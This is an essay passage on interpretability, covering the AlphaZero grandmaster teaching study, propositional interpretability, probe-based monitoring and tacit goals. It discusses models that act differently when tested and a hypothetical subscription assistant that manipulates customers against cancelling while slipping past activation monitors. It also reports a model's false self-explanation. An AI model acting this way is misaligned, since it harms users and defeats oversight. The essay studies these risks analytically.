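Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this problem and use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that a machine uses but people could never learn. People may be able to learn some of the machine's concepts that they initially lack, with effort and good teaching.

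Mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if few of the concepts that matter to a network's behaviour are alien to humans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this hope as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave others to define the class of systems precisely. There is some support for the claim that networks contain explanations, but it is still an assumption that people could understand them.

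### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best evidence for that assumption comes from chess. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that probes could extract many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have, and tried to teach them to some of the world's strongest players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

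They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since the stronger version had presumably learned something that the weaker one lacked. They then searched for concepts as follows:

1. They took the continuation that AlphaZero chose and compared it with worse ones that its search had rejected. They looked for a direction *v* along which the activations *z*⁺ from the chosen continuation scored higher than the activations *z*⁻ from a rejected one, at every step. Among the directions that did this, they took the one with the smallest total size of entries, which tends to leave most entries at zero.
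2. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. An early version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the right moves in positions that illustrated the concept, trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. They checked whether the concept was new to people. They tried to reconstruct *v* from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those remaining, so fewer than two in a hundred candidates survived both tests.

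Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
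| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took an extra move, but the advanced pawn left Black's king exposed. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad exchange, and still have the better position.

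Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. With only four players and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, differences in puzzle difficulty could account for some of the change. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. When the researchers trained the early version of AlphaZero, it learned more from the chosen positions than from random ones from its games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

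Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to describe and warn that their own descriptions may be incomplete. The players learned from examples, as chick sexers do, and may have ended up with a skill they couldn't fully explain either. So people can sometimes acquire a network's knowledge without being able to put it into words. That would be enough for a chess player who wants to win more games, but an investigator who has to tell a regulator what a system is doing would also need a description of it.

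The study also gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that were easy to teach to another program. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or encode familiar ones in a form the method couldn't detect.

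### Interpreting beliefs instead of features

In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that we should instead aim to explain AI systems by what they believe or want, as people usually explain each other's behaviour. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude (such as believing or hoping) to a proposition (such as that it is raining). Chalmers called the project *propositional interpretability*. One of its goals is a "thought log", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes.

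A list of active features would not be a record of the model's thoughts. If features for "Paris", "rain" and "tomorrow" are active, the model might be predicting rain in Paris tomorrow, doubting it, or writing a story in which a character hopes for it. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how the features combine and what the model does with the result.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that we can learn what a model believes by looking inside it. The usual approach is to find an internal state and check it against a list of criteria for belief. On one such list, a belief should usually be true, fit with other beliefs, occur across many subjects and guide behaviour. They object that states that aren't beliefs could meet the same criteria.

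Their example is acceptance, as when a defence lawyer treats a client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. During the trial, acceptance guides what the lawyer says just as a belief would, and it has to fit with the rest of the case. The two differ across situations, because a belief changes with the evidence and stays much the same when the practical stakes change, while acceptance depends on the stakes. A probe trained to recognise true statements in one setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

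Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with behaviour and systematically vary the circumstances, such as a language model's instructions, the wording of a request, the tools available or the earlier conversation. In one experiment they discuss, Jiayi Geng and colleagues had models state a view on a question such as banning single-use plastics and then make a related choice. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices often changed. Someone who wants to know whether a long conversation will make a model less predictable can use this result without deciding whether the model believes anything.

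Research on animals offers a precedent. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and scientists had studied their responses by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. The scientists realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals resemble messages from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

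Behaviour can mislead as well. One taxi network produced routes that suggested an incoherent map of Manhattan, but its activations contained a good one. And two networks that add by different methods may give identical answers in every test. Friedman and Duede don't want to abandon research on mechanisms, and they accept that a model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. That possibility is a strong reason to look inside the model, because more tests of the same kind would only produce more of the misleading behaviour.

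### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

The negative results led Smith and colleagues at DeepMind to stop treating the discovery of a network's true concepts as their main goal, partly because they weren't sure that such concepts exist. They now prefer to choose a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as catching harmful requests, and test whether a method does it better than simpler alternatives. The team later developed this approach in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

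An approximate explanation can be good enough for such a task. A doctor can use a thermometer to detect a fever without knowing what caused it, and people can use a linear probe to flag a request as probably harmful without knowing how the model represents harm. Probes also need so little compute that they can run all the time. Smith and colleagues expect that companies could already use them to monitor their most advanced models.

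This makes claim 2 matter much less in practice, since people can predict and control some of what a network does without a complete account of its representations. But the probe for harmful requests worked because people could supply thousands of labelled examples, and reliable examples of a model deceiving someone are much harder to collect. Deception involves trying to make someone believe what you don't believe yourself, so researchers would need to know what the model believes before they could label its statements. Smith warns against assuming that every state of interest has a simple direction of its own.

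### When a goal has no state of its own

Goals may be the most important states that a system can have without representing them explicitly. Smith's example is an organism that behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. A bacterium moves towards food, avoids poisons and divides when conditions are good. Together these behaviours serve reproduction very well, but nothing in the bacterium represents reproduction as a goal.

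An AI system could behave as though it had a goal that it doesn't explicitly represent. For example, a customer service assistant rewarded in training whenever customers kept their subscriptions might learn to mention discounts early, ask one more question before cancelling anything, and put the cancellation link at the end of a long message. An observer would say it was trying to stop people from leaving, but investigators might find features for discounts and links and none for keeping customers.

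They would then be wrong to conclude that the assistant had no such goal in any sense that matters to its customers. They also couldn't remove the goal by deleting one direction, the way researchers can remove information about a country, because each habit would need its own correction. A monitor that checked the activations for signs of bad intentions would never raise an alarm. The pattern would appear only when someone compared many conversations, such as those of customers who wanted to leave with those of customers who didn't.

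However, a tacit goal may be less dangerous in new situations than an explicit one, which is easier to find but can guide behaviour that nobody has seen before. Habits that served reproduction in one environment can fail in another, as when moths circle a lamp. Similarly, if the company moved cancellations to a separate website, the assistant's old habits might achieve nothing. A system that represented the goal of keeping customers, and could use it in planning, might instead find a way to interfere with the website.

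A planning system can combine tacit and explicit knowledge. AlphaZero's search is extremely flexible, although no single state represents its reasons for a move. But the search depends on an explicit number for how good each position is, and an investigator could start with that number. Language models also have some explicit short-range aims. Researchers have found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word influence how it writes the line. We don't yet know whether longer-term goals in such models have comparable states, and the bacterium example is a reason not to assume that they do.

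### Is it a double standard to demand readable reasons?

People trust many experts who can't fully explain what they do. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When a bank employee refuses a loan, we expect a reason, such as the applicant's low income, and we don't ask how the employee's brain produced the decision. They thought an automated system should also explain its decisions by giving reasons, and that we shouldn't require an account of its inner workings.

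They are right that people's explanations can be wrong or incomplete, as those of the stocking shoppers and the chick sexers were. Much of what an applicant needs to know also concerns reasons. Someone deciding whether to apply again wants to know what income would be enough, and a list of weights would not tell them that.

But the same words can be better evidence when they come from a person. We have long experience of how people think and of the mistakes they make, whereas a language model may define a concept correctly and then misapply it in ways we wouldn't expect. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 was exactly the kind of reason that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but it was false. When a model's explanations are less reliable than a person's, we need more evidence to meet the same standard.

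The scale of the decisions matters too. A single model can make the same mistake in every branch of a bank, whereas a biased loan officer affects the people who come to one desk, and a colleague may decide differently. We already ask more of people whose decisions have wide effects, as when judges have to publish their reasons.

Where people can check the results, a good record may be enough reason to trust a human or a machine. Egg producers don't need a chick sexer's reasons, because any mistakes become obvious as the chicks grow up. A network that sorted chicks equally well would deserve the same trust. Readable reasons matter more when mistakes stay hidden for years, or when the system may face situations unlike those in its record. A model with an undetected goal is the hardest case, because its record could be excellent until circumstances changed.

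It is also reasonable to ask more of machines than of people where machines are easier to test. If a loan program lists low income as the reason for a rejection, the bank can run the same application again with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. It can repeat this for thousands of applicants. The bank can't test a loan officer in the same way, because the officer would remember the original file.
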